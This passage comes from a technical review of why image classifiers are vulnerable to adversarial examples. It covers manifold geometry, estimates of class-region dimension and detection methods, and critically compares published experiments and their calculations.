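Both theorems limit only the gradient at the data point, and this suggests but does not prove that the boundary is further away. Melamed and colleagues therefore used PGD to measure the distance in three-layer networks. One dataset was points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784-dimensional space, and the other was MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components. Smaller initial weights in the first layer moved the boundary further away in directions perpendicular to the data subspace but had almost no effect on the distance within it.

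### Widening the gap between n and d

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover initial weights would not matter if training fully converged. With the logistic loss, the trained part of the weights grows without limit, so the fixed part eventually becomes negligible. But this can take extremely long. In the small example, a tenfold increase in the trained weights would raise the score from 2 to 20, where the derivative of the loss is about two billionths. Haldar and colleagues accept that the initial weights matter when training is finite, but they look for a cause that would remain after convergence.

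In one model, the data form k clusters. Each cluster varies in d dimensions and has its own random shift in the full n-dimensional space. The shift is constant within a cluster, so a network can use it to help identify the class. Training then gives the network weights in directions along which no cluster varies, and an attacker can exploit those weights.

For two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence, Haldar and colleagues derived upper bounds on the perturbation needed to change the class. The table shows how these bounds scale if each shift has a variance of d/n per input. It omits constant factors and a factor for how evenly the clusters divide between the classes.

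| Attack | Euclidean length | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|
| Off the manifold | √(d/k) · √(n/(n − d)) | √(d · n · log(2(n − d))) / (n − d) |
| On the manifold, for large n | √(d/k) | √d |

The Euclidean bound for off-manifold attacks depends on codimension in the same way as the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, and it levels off as the number of inputs, n, grows. The maximum-norm bound keeps falling towards zero because the attacker can spread the change over more inputs. With d = 100, increasing n from 200 to 2,000 lowers the Euclidean bound by 27% and the maximum-norm bound by 79%. The Euclidean bounds for on-manifold and off-manifold attacks end up about the same size, so they do not show that leaving the manifold is easier.

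Haldar and colleagues tested this on simulated clusters with d = 100. As n grew, an unrestricted PGD attack increasingly left the manifold. The remedies of Melamed and colleagues, starting from weights 100 times smaller or adding a weight penalty, improved robustness only slightly. These remedies therefore do little when the network has learned to use off-manifold directions.

They also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which increased the number of inputs from 784 to as many as 1,156 without changing the digits. The Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network fell, then levelled off. This is good evidence that uninformative inputs can bring the decision boundary closer in absolute terms.

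Haldar and colleagues' experiment with ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches is harder to interpret. As the images grew from 64 to 320 pixels per side, the number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of d rose only from 20.9 to 22.8. Networks for larger images were easier to fool, but the researchers used the same maximum-norm budget for the attack at every size. That budget allows a Euclidean perturbation five times longer on the largest images than on the smallest, so it is unclear whether the boundary moved closer or whether off-manifold directions were responsible.

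### Covering the neighbourhood of a manifold

Adversarial training should help in off-manifold directions because it shows the network points outside the data. An idealised version guarantees the correct class everywhere within a distance ε of each training point, so each point has a ball of radius ε around it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that these balls can cover the whole manifold and still miss nearly all of its neighbourhood, the set of points within ε of the manifold. If N training points lie on a manifold of d-dimensional volume V, the share of the neighbourhood that the balls cover is at most about

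(N · εᵈ / V) · (2π/(n − d))^(d/2)

when the codimension is large.

They illustrate this with two parallel square planes, one for each class, which are 20 units wide and 2 units apart. A grid of 225 training points on each plane is enough for balls of radius 1 around the points to cover the planes. But the balls cover at most 29% of the planes' neighbourhood in codimension 10, 3.5% in codimension 100 and 0.7% in codimension 500.

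This happens because most of the neighbourhood's volume lies near its outer edge. In codimension 100, half of the volume is more than 0.993 from the plane. A ball of radius 1 around a training point reaches a point that far out only if the training point is within about 0.12 of that point's projection onto the plane, but the training points are 1.4 apart. The number of training points needed to cover the whole neighbourhood grows at least in proportion to (n − d)^(d/2).

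A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, largely avoids this problem. Moving a point perpendicular to both planes increases its squared distance to every training point by the same amount, so the nearest one stays the same. Only movement towards the other plane matters. With the same 450 training points, the classifier is therefore correct for every perturbation shorter than 0.75, whatever the codimension. For parallel planes of dimension d, the ball-based guarantee needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many training points as nearest-neighbour classification for the same robustness, or 8,192 times as many when d is 26.

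Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on the planes using PGD perturbations of length up to 1. They still found adversarial examples less than 1 away from the data, and this distance shrank as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 6,498 made the networks more robust, especially in low codimension, but they remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points. Networks trained normally on the two circles also became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose.

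On MNIST, perturbations with a maximum norm of 0.5 reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier still labelled 78% of the same images correctly. However, those perturbations were designed to fool the network. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it too, although some of the altered digits also began to look like the wrong class to a person.

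Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the directions of FGSM perturbations on the circles. In codimension 1, 88% were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% of random directions. In codimension 500, 93% were, but nearly all random directions would also be that close, because only one of the 501 dimensions runs along the circle. In high codimension, a large perpendicular component is therefore weak evidence that an attack favors directions off the manifold, unless it exceeds that of a random direction.

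### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, give a more general account of how the decision boundary ends up close to the data. They argue that if the image manifold is a horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional room, training makes the boundary lie almost flat along the sheet, with shallow dimples that pass below the cats and above the dogs, rather than form a vertical wall between them. This happens because bending the boundary slightly up or down at each training image is easier than winding it between the classes within the sheet. A very short vertical move then changes the network's answer without making a cat look any more like a dog.

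This model could explain an odd result that Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They altered training images so that an existing network misclassified them, for example birds as cats and cats as deer. They then trained a new network on the altered images with these wrong labels, and it still classified many ordinary test images correctly. In this model, the altered birds lie slightly on the cat side of the sheet and the altered cats slightly on the other side. A boundary that separates them passes close to the original boundary, so it also labels unaltered cats correctly.

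The model predicts that adversarial perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with d = 128 and n = 3,072, where they knew the manifold exactly. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. A random direction gives a ratio of about √(n/d), or 4.9. On two curved manifolds, the average ratios were 33 and 18, so the perturbations were much closer to perpendicular than random directions are.

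On a flat manifold the ratio was 1.0001, so the attack stayed almost entirely within the manifold. Shamir and colleagues had expected this because the classes were linearly separable, so the network could separate them without forming dimples. But the result is hard to reconcile with Melamed and colleagues' theorem that leftover weights produce short perturbations off a flat subspace. The leftover weights may have been very small compared with the trained ones.

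For real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. The table compares the ratios for PGD attacks with those for random directions. It also shows how much longer a perturbation had to be when they confined the attack to the approximate manifold or to directions perpendicular to it.

| Images | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for PGD | Length on the manifold, relative to unrestricted PGD | Length off the manifold, relative to unrestricted PGD |
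|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

Attacks off the manifold needed much shorter perturbations, which Shamir and colleagues see as strong support for their model. However, the scaling law for random subspaces predicts that confining an attacker to any random subspace of the same dimension would also lengthen the perturbation, by the factor in the first column of numbers. Attacking along the manifold was about as hard as attacking along random directions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and considerably easier on MNIST. The networks may therefore have no special weakness off the manifold, and attacks may leave it simply because it contains so few of the available directions.

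Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular directions for each CIFAR-10 image, which lead to a similar conclusion without an autoencoder. If d is at most 26, the manifold has at most 26 perpendicular directions at any point, so at least 48% of the combined squared length of the 50 must lie off the manifold.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Off-manifold directions cannot explain every adversarial example, because some lie on the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues had already found such examples on their spheres, and Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for them in more realistic images. They generated pictures of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts by shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting each letter, so they knew the manifold exactly. They also used real handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST)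 and faces (CelebA), and approximated the manifold of each class by training a separate image generator on that class.

To stay on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues applied PGD to the generator's inputs instead of to the pixels. For a letter, this means searching for a slightly different position, angle or shape that the network misclassifies. Because the generator produces only one class, the correct label should stay the same. They found such examples in every dataset, but these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. A person could describe the changes in the altered images, such as a missing tail on an 8 or a missing collar on a pullover.

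On-manifold adversarial examples behaved like ordinary classification errors. When Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed, except on networks with adversarial training. Training on on-manifold examples also improved accuracy on new images, especially when training data were scarce and the approximation of the manifold was good.

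More data therefore seems to help against on-manifold attacks but not, alone, against attacks on the pixels. This fits the argument about untrained weights, since extra images from the same subspace would not change the weights perpendicular to it. It also fits Stutz and colleagues' finding that networks trained on pixel attacks needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary networks. Networks trained this way have to learn the right answer in many directions along which ordinary images do not vary.

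Stutz and colleagues also measured how far the pixel attacks moved images from the manifold. For the letters, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so nearly the whole perturbation pointed off the manifold. But a random perturbation would do the same, because the manifold for a fixed font and letter has only six dimensions in a 784-dimensional pixel space. About 99.6% of the length of a random perturbation would be perpendicular to it.

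The evidence for on-manifold examples is strongest for the artificial letters. On real images, an imperfect generator may produce pictures slightly off the true manifold. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their on-manifold faces were not very realistic.

### Do photographs lie on a manifold?

All these accounts assume that images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface. This is not literally true of photographs. A camera sensor adds a small random error to every pixel, so photographs vary at least slightly in all n directions.

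Estimates of d are inconclusive. Haldar and colleagues applied three estimation methods to MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two gave about 13 and 15 for MNIST and 28 and 32 for CIFAR-10, while the third gave a higher value for MNIST (38) than for CIFAR-10 (9). Methods based on distances between neighbouring images also cannot detect variation as small as adversarial perturbations, which are much smaller than those distances.

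Melamed and colleagues support their assumption of a linear subspace by showing that 216 principal components contain 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. But the remaining 5% is large compared with the size of an adversarial perturbation. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, a typical image is at a Euclidean distance of about 3.1 from the 216-dimensional subspace, while a perturbation of about 0.3 was enough to fool the network in Shamir and colleagues' experiment. A flat subspace of this size therefore describes the images poorly at the scale of an attack, though a curved manifold could fit them more closely.

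The argument about off-manifold directions can hold even if the data do not lie exactly on a manifold. Suppose a sensor adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of 3,072 inputs. The noise moves the image by about 0.55, further than an adversarial perturbation of 0.3. But it typically moves the image by only 0.01 in any one direction, so a perturbation of 0.3 in a single direction is 30 standard deviations of the noise. A detector that measured only total distance from the manifold could miss the attack, even though the training data contained no image so far out in that direction.

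Noise also trains the network in these directions, but very little. In a linear model trained with squared error, noise with standard deviation σ acts like a weight penalty. On average, each step of gradient descent multiplies the perpendicular weights by 1 − ησ². With σ = 0.01 and a step size of η = 0.1, halving these weights takes about 69,000 steps.

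## The effective dimension of the region a network assigns to a class

A network assigns a class to every point in the unit cube, and almost all of these points look like static. The set of inputs it classifies as "cat" therefore extends far beyond photographs of cats. In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed that adversarial examples exist because these sets have high dimension. They estimated that the set for each class spreads over nearly every dimension of the input space, and argued that such a set must come very close to any image, including a photograph of a dog.

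### Sampling a class region

The class region is the set of all inputs for which a network gives a particular class a probability above some threshold, here 90% for CIFAR-10. Salvatore and colleagues call it a perceptual manifold. To draw a sample from it, they start with uniform noise, an image whose values are chosen independently between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient of the class's log probability until the probability reaches the threshold, which amounts to a targeted PGD attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. For CIFAR-10 they collected up to a million samples per region.

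### Two measures of dimension

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary in three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6²/18 = 2. It would be 3 if the variances were equal and 1 if all the variance were in one direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call it a soft count because directions with little variance hardly affect it. Adding a fourth direction with a variance of 0.01 raises the ratio only from 2 to 2.007.

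The two-nearest-neighbour estimate is local because it uses only the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. If the samples have roughly constant density on a d-dimensional surface, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ when the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/μ of the sample, which happens with probability μ^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 1.41 when d is 2 and 1.029 when d is 24. Fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives an estimate of d.

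Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced this estimate in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* and tested it on data with up to 20 dimensions. In one test, they put 50,000 points on a plane and added faint noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 of the points, the estimate was 2, but it rose as they included more because neighbours became close enough for the noise to matter. The estimate therefore depends on how closely the samples are spaced.

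The two-nearest-neighbour estimate is far too low in thousands of dimensions. A million images of pure noise, each with 3,072 input values, would give an estimate of only about 460, because even the nearest neighbours are almost as far apart as any other pair. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat their high estimates as lower bounds.

### Results for networks and photographs

For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the participation ratio of a class region was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For photographs of a single class, the participation ratio was about 10, and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate of their dimension was about 24. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

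Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text description. The region of images that score highly for a given description had a participation ratio of about 135,000. Samples for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, as did samples for a control string of random letters.

They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under attack. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class, and all its samples looked like noise. Another, with a robust accuracy of 71%, produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer from regions with participation ratios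 of 140, 133 and 80, respectively.

The starting noise was also farther from class regions with fewer dimensions. The average squared Euclidean distance was about 600 for regions with the lowest participation ratios and fell towards zero for those with the highest. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires class regions with about as few dimensions as human concepts have.

### From dimension to distance

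To explain the link, they model a class region as a solid ellipsoid that extends in k directions and is flat in the other n − k. Its centre and the starting image are both random points in the cube. Each coordinate of a random point has variance 1/12, so each coordinate of the difference between the two points has variance 1/6.

The starting image must close the whole gap in the flat directions, which contributes (n − k)/6 to the average squared distance. Along the other k directions, the starting image is typically √(k/6) from the centre, and it only has to reach the ellipsoid's surface. If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths, then

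average squared distance ≈ (n − k)/6 + (√(k/6) − R)²,

where the second term counts as zero if R is larger than √(k/6). The table shows the distance for 3,072 inputs when the ellipsoid is wide enough for the second term to vanish.

| Dimension k of the region | Squared distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470 | 21.7 |
| 1,500 | 262 | 16.2 |
| 3,000 | 12 | 3.5 |
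| 3,060 | 2 | 1.4 |

The formula reproduces the general trend but not the values at either end. In the model, the squared distance can't exceed n/6, or 512, but the largest measured values were about 600. Measured values can exceed the model's limit because the measured distance is only an upper bound, and because class regions may lie nearer the corners of the cube than a random centre would.

When k is large, the result depends on R. An ellipsoid with k = 3,060 and the same variance in each direction as uniform noise has an R of about 16. This makes the second term 44 and the predicted distance 6.8, but the measured distances for such regions were close to zero. The error comes from placing the centre at random. Samples that stay close to uniform noise are centred on mid-grey, and placing the ellipsoid there reduces the predicted distance to 1.

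Photographs can be even closer to a change of class. The shortest perturbations Paiton and colleagues found for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were nearly all shorter than 0.25, but they moved images into the nearest wrong class rather than to 90% confidence in a chosen class.

A single ellipsoid is also a very simple model of a class region. *Multi-attacks* (2023) reports that one perturbation, added to many images at once, can make the network assign each image to a class chosen for it. If this works for 100 images and ten classes, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible ways to assign the classes, and the paper estimates that each image is surrounded by roughly that many separate high-confidence regions.

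### Dimension, spread and volume

In the usual mathematical sense, a class region almost always has dimension n. A network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so if an input has a probability of 95%, all sufficiently close inputs have one above 90%. The region therefore contains a small n-dimensional ball around that input. More generally, a set where a continuous function exceeds a threshold is open, and *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) uses this fact to define the region in which a classifier keeps its answer. The same argument applies to standard and robust networks, so a participation ratio of 250 can't mean that the region has only 250 dimensions.

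The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across directions. A rectangle 1 unit long and 0.001 wide is two-dimensional, but points drawn from it have a participation ratio barely above 1. Points drawn from 3,072 thin wires through the centre of the cube, one parallel to each axis, have a participation ratio of 3,072, although the wires have almost no volume. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence that networks assign exponentially more images to a class than people do. That may well be true, but it is a claim about volume, which Salvatore and colleagues did not measure.

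The comparison with photographs is also uneven. A person would still recognise a cat in a photograph with faint static on every pixel, so the set of images that people call cats is full-dimensional too. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are a small part of that set, while the network's samples come from anywhere that gradient ascent reaches. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of language models, notes that noise of equal strength in all directions pulls the participation ratio towards the number of input dimensions. In an informal blog post, one critic added noise to images while keeping the object recognisable, and raised both estimates to about 250, roughly the level of the most robust networks.

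### What the samples inherit from the starting noise

Uniform noise has the same variance, 1/12, in every direction, so its true participation ratio is n. A finite sample gives a slightly lower value. For pure noise, Chun and colleagues' formula reduces to

1/measured ratio ≈ 1/number of samples + 1/n.

A million images of uniform noise, with no network involved, would thus have a measured ratio of about 3,063 in 3,072 input dimensions and about 130,800 in 150,528. These almost exactly match the values reported for the standard CIFAR-10 network and, if its sample was also about a million, for the ResNet-50. The figure for CLIP is slightly higher than the formula gives for a million samples, a difference the formula does not account for.

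This also undermines the distance of 1.4 in the table. That distance depends on the effective dimension being 12 below 3,072, but a million samples of pure noise would already give a value about nine below 3,072.

For standard networks, gradient ascent changes the noise very little. Suppose every image moves a distance of 1 along the same line, half of them in each direction. This puts the whole change in one dimension, which lowers the participation ratio as much as a random shift of that length can. The variance along the line rises from 0.083 to 1.083, but the ratio falls only to about 2,935. A short distance to the class region therefore guarantees a high participation ratio, whatever the region's shape.

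Other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues fit this explanation. For standard networks, the variances of the samples along their principal components cluster around 0.1, close to uniform noise's variance of 1/12. The samples also contain fine and coarse detail in equal strength, as white noise does, whereas photographs contain mostly coarse detail.

Changing the starting point should then change the measured dimension. The same blog post describes a test that started from solid-colour images instead of noise. The participation ratio dropped to about 3 and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate to about 13. These low estimates are no more reliable as measures of the region's true dimension than the high ones, but they show how strongly the result depends on where the search begins.

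The low values for robust networks are more informative. A squared distance of 600 is more than the typical 512 between two random noise images, so those samples have moved far enough to lose most of their original noise. They could still have spread over thousands of directions, but they didn't. Robust networks evidently need more structure in an image before they become confident, as the recognisable horse and deer also suggest. But this may be a consequence of robustness rather than its cause. Adversarial training moves the boundary further away, so the noise images have to change more, which can lower the measured dimension.

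### A different measurement with random planes

Two of the three researchers had earlier measured class regions by a method that does not depend on the spread of samples. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a training image from another class, chose a random m-dimensional flat subspace through it, and searched that subspace for an input that the network assigned to the target class with a probability of 50%. Two random flat subspaces usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least n, the dimension of the input space. So if m is the smallest dimension at which the search reliably succeeds, the effective dimension of the class region is n − m.

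This method also gave values above 3,000 for standard CIFAR-10 networks, so starting from noise is not the only reason for the high figures. But the method has a similar weakness as an explanation of adversarial examples. If pixel values have no limits, almost any random line through an image crosses a linear classifier's boundary somewhere, so the effective dimension is n − 1 whether the boundary is 0.1 away or 10.

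Fort and colleagues also found the opposite relation between dimension and robustness. Networks that were more robust to random noise, blur and other common image corruptions had class regions of higher dimension, as did wider networks and those trained on more data. The exception was averaging the predictions of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. These networks were not trained adversarially, and resisting random corruption is different from resisting an attack, so both sets of results can be right. But they rule out a general rule that lower dimension, however it is measured, makes a network more robust.

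The two studies' results differ even for photographs. Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of 260 for a CIFAR-10 class, not 10. They also reported that 98 principal components held 90% of the variance. That would limit the ratio to about 121, so the 260 figure probably comes from a different calculation.

### Testing whether dimension is the cause

Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the sampling, starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise. The distances to the "truck" region were slightly shorter than those from noise but strongly correlated with them, which supports using noise to compare the networks' distances. They did not compare the participation ratios of the new samples, so the experiment doesn't show how much the measured dimension depends on the starting images.

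They found the same relations between robust accuracy, dimension and distance in 13 networks on ImageNet, using nine classes and a threshold of 80%. The pattern is therefore not limited to small images. However, the samples again began as uniform noise, so the alternative explanation applies there too.

On CIFAR-10, the participation ratios levelled off as the sample size approached a million, while the two-nearest-neighbour estimates kept rising. The ranking of the networks stayed the same at every sample size. These checks address random sampling error, but the participation ratio of pure noise would level off in the same way.

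A classifier can be robust even when its class regions are high-dimensional. In Tanay and Griffin's linear problem, where the right half of each 100 by 100 image is black or white, the classifier has no adversarial examples, and the data lie a Euclidean distance of about 35 from the boundary. Each class occupies about half of the cube, and uniform samples from either half have a participation ratio of nearly 10,000. Random noise lies only about 0.3 from the boundary, so noise can be close to the boundary even when the data are far from it.

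A better measurement would use samples that no longer depend on their starting images, for instance by moving each one at random inside the class region for a long time. Researchers could check this independence by testing whether samples started from noise, photographs and plain colours give similar results. They could also compare each network's samples with noise images moved the same distance in random directions, which would show how much of the participation ratio the distance alone explains.

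Testing whether low dimension causes robustness would require changing the dimension directly. Salvatore and colleagues used existing networks, none of them trained to have low-dimensional class regions. One could instead train otherwise identical networks with a penalty that shrinks the spread of the class region far from the data, without showing them any adversarial examples, and then attack them from photographs. If the boundary moved away from the photographs as the dimension fell, that would support their hypothesis. If lowering the dimension left the boundary where it was, low dimension would be at most a by-product of robust training.

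## Detecting adversarial inputs from geometry and noise

Ordinary photographs vary very little in most of the directions an attacker can use, so a perturbation in one of those directions might reveal the attack. This helps a detector only if the perturbation stands out from the harmless variation in clean images. Both the perturbation and that variation can change with the number of inputs, n.

### A test for movement off the manifold

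Suppose clean images lie on a flat, known manifold, except that the camera adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input. For each image, a defender can find the nearest point on the manifold and subtract it, leaving a residual perpendicular to the manifold. The defender then adds up the squares of the residual's components and flags the image if this sum, the residual energy, is unusually high.

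Let k be the codimension and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The residual energy of a clean image has a mean of kσ² and a standard deviation of σ²√(2k). A perturbation of length L that points off the manifold is almost perpendicular to the noise, so it raises the energy by about L². It therefore stands out by three standard deviations when

L² = 3σ²√(2k), or L ≈ 2.06 · σ · k^(1/4).

This length is 0.15 for a codimension of 3,000 and 0.41 for one of 150,000. A detector with its threshold at three standard deviations would catch half the attacks of this length and raise a false alarm on about one in 700 clean images.

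The noise is much longer than these perturbations, at 0.55 and 3.87. The test can still work because concentration of measure makes the length of the noise almost the same in every image, with a standard deviation of only 0.007 at both sizes.

A defender who knew the direction of the attack could measure the residual along that direction alone, where a perturbation of 0.03 would equal three standard deviations of the noise at either size. The threshold rises with codimension because a defender who doesn't know the direction has to measure the residual in every direction, which adds noise from each one.

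### Comparison with the boundary distance

Extra inputs help this test only if the boundary distance grows faster than the fourth root of n. The table starts from a distance of 0.3 at a codimension of 3,000 and shows how much the shortest successful attack would stand out.

| Boundary distance as n grows | Distance at 150,000 | Standard deviations at 3,000 | Standard deviations at 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
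| Stays the same | 0.30 | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| Grows as the fourth root of n | 0.80 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Grows as the square root of n (fixed MSE) | 2.12 | 11.6 | 82 |

If the Euclidean distance stays the same as the input dimension grows, as it does for typical random networks, the attack becomes almost impossible to distinguish from the noise. But if the MSE stays the same, the attack becomes easier to detect, even though it looks no stronger to a person.

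The networks trained by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fall on both sides of the break-even point. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, the perturbation grew 2.6-fold as the number of inputs rose 39-fold, while the detection threshold would have grown 2.5-fold. For the adversarially trained MobileNet on ResynthDB, the perturbation shrank from 0.93 to 0.32 while the threshold would have risen from 0.22 to 0.54, so the test would easily have detected the attack on the small images but usually missed it on the large ones.

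These figures are optimistic because they assume the defender knows the noise level exactly. If the noise level varies between images with a standard deviation of 1%, the threshold rises to 0.17 at a codimension of 3,000 and to 0.96 at 150,000. An error in the noise level affects every input equally, so it doesn't average out, and the threshold grows almost as fast as √n. Real noise levels vary by much more than 1%, for instance between bright and dark scenes.

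### Distance from a learned manifold

In practice, the defender has to learn the manifold from examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Data Manifolds*, Jha, Jang and colleagues proposed learning a low-dimensional manifold from the training images and scoring each new image by its distance from that manifold. The method needs no labels, no examples of attacks and no change to the classifier.

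In tests on PGD attacks, adversarial images lay further from the manifold than clean ones. The distance also increased with the attack's confidence, meaning how strongly the model assigns the altered image to the wrong class. This fits the residual test, where doubling the length of a perturbation quadruples the extra energy. Attacks that stop just past the decision boundary are therefore the hardest to detect.

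Errors in the learned manifold can easily hide such an attack. A typical CIFAR-10 image lies about 3.1 from the flat subspace of 216 principal components, and a perpendicular perturbation of 0.3 raises this distance only to 3.11. The distance varies far more than that among clean images. A more flexible manifold may fit better, but it can reveal the attack only if its errors are predictable to within a small fraction of their size.

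Distance from the manifold also can't distinguish an attack from harmless noise of the same length, because both point almost entirely off the manifold. It can't detect adversarial examples that lie on the manifold either.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how the number of neighbours grows around an image instead of how far the image lies from a manifold. If F(r) is the probability that a random clean image lies within a distance r of the image x, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at that distance is

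LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r),

where F′ is the derivative of F. On a d-dimensional surface with evenly spread data, F(r) grows as rᵈ and the formula gives exactly d. The LID of x itself is the limit as r shrinks to zero.

Ma and colleagues estimated local intrinsic dimensionality from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. Their formula is nearly the same as the one Pope and colleagues used, but it includes the furthest of these neighbours in the average. The estimate is high when the neighbours are all about equally far away. For example, three neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give an estimate of 3.3, while neighbours at 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 19.

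Ma and colleagues argued that adversarial images should have a high LID because an attacker can change an image in all n directions, moving it into a region of much higher dimension than the data. Its neighbours are also likely to come from several manifolds instead of one.

Moving off the manifold does raise the estimate, but a simple calculation suggests that the effect on pixels is tiny. If x lies at a height h above a flat d-dimensional sheet of data, the LID at distance r becomes

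d · r² / (r² − h²).

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found that a typical PGD attack on CIFAR-10 left the altered image only 0.075 times as far from its original as from its nearest other neighbour. At this ratio (h/r), the LID rises by 0.6%, from 26 to about 26.15. LID estimates vary too much for any detector to use such a small difference.

The results of Ma and colleagues fit this calculation. They computed the LID from the pixels and from the network's activity at every layer. On CIFAR-10, the estimates for adversarial images became distinguishable only in the last, fully connected layers, and the difference was largest at the output, which is just ten probabilities. The high number of input dimensions therefore can't explain why the attack is visible there. More likely, the network amplifies the perturbation. Roth and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations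 changed a network's internal features much more than random noise of about the same length.

For their detector, Ma and colleagues estimated the LID at every layer, using random batches of 100 clean images and 20 or 30 neighbours. They trained a logistic regression to separate adversarial images from clean images and from images with random noise of the same length as the attack. The noisy images matter because a detector that flags every unusual image would be of little use. The table gives the AUROC for each attack, counting both clean and noisy images as unattacked.

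| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.9% | 82.4% | 97.6% |
| Iterated FGSM, stopping at the first error | 99.6% | 82.5% | 87.6% |
| Iterated FGSM, fixed number of steps | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| CW | 99.2% | 98.9% | 97.6% |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, attacks that continued past the boundary were much easier to detect than those that stopped at the first misclassification, as Jha and colleagues' manifold distances would suggest. But the CW attack also aims to stop close to the boundary, and the detector still had a high AUROC on it. Both datasets have images with 3,072 inputs, yet the AUROC for FGSM differed by 15 percentage points between them, so n alone doesn't determine how well the detector works.

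A detector trained only on FGSM still reached an AUROC of 93.3% for CW attacks on CIFAR-10. However, the published procedure measures each altered image using a batch of clean images that includes the altered image's own original. A defender would not normally have the original, and it is unclear how much including it affected the scores.

### Why random noise rarely exposes a vulnerable image

Another approach is to add random noise to an image and see whether the network changes its answer. In high dimension, the answer usually stays the same even for an image close to the boundary, because almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary.

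Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, derived a limit on the chance of failure. For an image at a distance ε from a flat boundary, they drew a random point from the ball of radius δ around the image. The probability that the point lies across the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

With a ball ten times as wide as the boundary distance, this is about one in ten million for 3,072 inputs and about 10⁻³²⁹ for 150,528 inputs. A defender could test an image with millions of noise patterns and see no change of class, even though an attacker can easily change it.

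Sutton and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. For each image, they found an adversarial perturbation, then tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose width was 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the adversarial one. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, at least one random perturbation changed the network's classification for 0.17%, 2.6% and 41% of vulnerable test images, respectively. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share was 2.5% even with the widest ball.

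Testing with random noise therefore misses most vulnerable images, but it detects many more than it would if the boundary were flat. At ten times the adversarial length, the formula limits the share on CIFAR-10 to about 0.02%, but the observed share was 41%. The boundary may curve towards the images, or the attack may have missed shorter perturbations. If the attack's perturbations were typically 1.6 times too long, that would be enough to explain the 41%. The difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is consistent with the predicted effect of n, but the networks and the number of classes also differed.

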